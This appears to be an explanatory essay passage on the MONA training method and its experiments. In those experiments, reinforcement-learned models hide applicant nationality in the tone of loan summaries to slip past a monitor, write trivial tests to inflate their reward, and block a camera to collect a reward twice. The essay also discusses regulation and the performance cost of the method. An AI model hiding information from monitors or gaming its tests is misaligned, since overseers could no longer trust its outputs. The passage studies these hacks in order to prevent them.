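In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject them using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality,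 and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

Farquhar and colleagues then let a frozen model make the final decision and used the result as the approval for the rewriting step. The model learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model made the rewarded decision, and the hack returned. AggreVaTe collects its costs in the same way, except that an expert finishes the run, so the expert can complete a hack without noticing it.

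A more capable predictor can create a similar problem. If the overseer based its approval on a prediction market, traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the slanted summary without knowing why it was valuable.

In a second experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests and code that passed them, which earned a high measured reward but did poorly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code. Farquhar and colleagues had prompted the model to program badly at first, to leave room for improvement.

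The third task is set in a small grid world, where the agent is supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects this, but the agent can obstruct the camera's view with another block and collect the reward twice. An agent trained one step at a time did not learn this trick, while agents that optimised over enough steps did. When the overseer's predictions were noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but some horizons still gave good results without the trick.

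These tasks were small and built to contain a hack, and those with language models had only two steps. In the loan task, the researchers once reversed the monitor's penalty by accident and the results hardly changed, so the monitor can't have been what kept nationality out of the wording. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step, such as code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers.

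### The limit as a cost

A developer who trains only on an overseer's judgement gives up whatever the overseer can't appreciate. AlphaGo learned from the outcomes of games and passed the best human players, and Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would struggle to produce a move like AlphaGo's move 37. If systems trained on outcomes are more useful, developers have a strong incentive to choose them, and a safe method offers no protection if nobody uses it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues accept part of this criticism, describing their own approach as a path to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" rather than to the best performance possible.

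Supporters of the limit can reply that some of the lost performance is illusory. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. In most other tasks, the measured reward only approximates the real goal, so a surprising strategy may exploit flaws in the measure. In the programming experiment, the method with the higher measured reward produced worse code.

Their opponents can answer that developers usually find such flaws and correct them. Farquhar and colleagues agree that this works for now. They don't recommend MONA for current systems and would rather see better monitoring first. But they expect correction to fail once systems use strategies that people can't evaluate. In the loan experiment, the monitor already missed the nationality hidden in the tone of the summaries. Farquhar and colleagues suggest reserving MONA for cases where even rare hidden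 failures are unacceptable.

Cohen and Hutter propose regulation to address the problem of incentives. It would restrict systems that plan over long periods to maximise a reward, and treat imitators more leniently. This would keep the less safe option off the market, but few of today's leading language models would benefit from the leniency, since most combine imitation with reinforcement learning.

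Stronger overseers would make the limit less restrictive, because the learner could then match a person with many capable assistants. They would also weaken the case for the limit as a protection. Such a team could do things that no person has done, so past human behaviour would be a poor guide to what a learner that faithfully imitated the team might do.
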